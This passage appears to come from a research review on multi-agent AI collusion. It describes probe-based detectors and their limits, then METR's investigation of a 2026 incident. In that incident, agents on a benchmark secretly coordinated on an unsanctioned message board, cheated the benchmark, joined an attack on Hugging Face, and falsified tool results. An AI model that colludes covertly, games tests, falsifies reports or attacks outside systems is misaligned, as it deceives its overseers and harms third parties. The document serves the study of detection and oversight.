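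Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added the missing comparison with agents that are told to collude but refuse. In their version of the committee task, played by Qwen3-14B, these agents received the same instruction as the colluders, plus a note that they had decided to refuse. A probe trained with the NARCBench method separated them from colluders no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46.

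Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples, and another on agents that had all received the same prompt and could choose whether to join. They tested both with the instruction in the agents' context and with it cut out:

| Comparison | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, instruction present | 1.00 | 0.93 |
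| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents free to choose: those who joined and those who refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The first probe seems to have relied mainly on the instruction and the note about refusing. Removing text also gives a probe unfamiliar hidden states, which could account for part of the drop in accuracy. But the second probe kept more of its accuracy when the same text was removed, and it could not have learned to detect the instruction, because every agent in its training data had received it. Hidden states therefore contain some information about the decision, but not yet enough for a reliable alarm, since the best version of the second probe caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

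Timing can also inflate a detector's score. After the vote, a rule that looked for votes for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990. Mohsin and Rahman therefore scored every detector before the vote and counted both failed and successful attempts. Monitors that read only the conversation did poorly under these conditions, but in 57% of attempts no colluder had yet argued publicly for the colluders' option, so the text contained little evidence of collusion.

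The researchers also fine-tuned some agents on colluders' replies to test the probe on a goal held in the weights instead of a prompt. The probe trained with refusers distinguished these agents from ones fine-tuned on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its original alarm threshold, it also flagged 21% of the teams with agents fine-tuned on honest replies. The probe may have detected a collusive goal or some other trace of the replies used for fine-tuning.

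Erasing the probe's direction while colluders wrote lowered their success rate from 41% to 26%, and erasing a random direction did not lower it. The model seems to use this part of its hidden state when it colludes. Adding the direction to refusers did not make them collude, so it probably does not control the decision to collude.

The larger problem for tracing information between agents is that these probes work even without a link between agents. In an early version of Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark, a probe flagged a lone agent with the collusion instruction every time. Their later detector identified the exact members of each colluding group, but they report that this mostly reflected which agents had received the instruction. The instruction is a common cause of the colluders' similar scores. To find out what the colluders told each other, a researcher would have to change the private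 messages and see whether the colluders' later behaviour or hidden states changed, much as Kumarappan and Mujoo varied the replies from peers.

### A shared message board

Agents can also exchange information through a shared place that nobody intended for communication. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents told one another.

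The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. In the first message, an agent asked for help with a task that was impossible, and questions and requests were very common that evening. Later messages were mainly findings and ideas, mostly about how to cheat on the benchmark. Agents with identical tasks formed teams. Others posted files, experimental results and assignments for particular agents, along with labels such as HOLD and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's work. In a typical request, the sender named itself and the addressee, described its situation, asked for details of the other agent's research and gave a label to use in the reply.

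One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that came from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. An agent's information could therefore reach agents it had never addressed.

The investigators worked from two sets of records. The first was a copy of the storage area that served as the main board, with about 20 million entries. While running, the agents had started to begin their messages with "zz", apparently because this put the messages first in the list. The investigators used this prefix to narrow the records to 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. Once reassembled, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

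The second set held about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, including their written reasoning. The investigators could follow a finding from one agent to the next by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times.

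METR checked how complete its transcripts were by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that gaps in them reduced coverage of the activity itself to a little over 90%. Some agents had also communicated outside the board, and about 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it may have missed subtler ones.

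The investigators could not read it all in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also ran about 5% of the agents involved. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR warns that its account may be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and may make their coordination seem more impressive than it was.

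It is still very likely that the agents influenced one another, rather than merely acting alike because they ran on the same models and had similar tasks. Those similarities could explain why many of them had the same idea, but not why they used one another's names, answered under the labels they had been given or carried out assignments from a particular agent. Their behaviour also changed after specific messages. When one agent posted that it had reproduced another's finding, hundreds left other projects to work on it.

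It is harder to establish how much any single message mattered. A transcript shows what an agent read, what it wrote about the message and what it did next, but not what it would have done without that message. The direct test would be to restart the agent from the same point with the message removed. METR could not run this test on about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind them after the incident.
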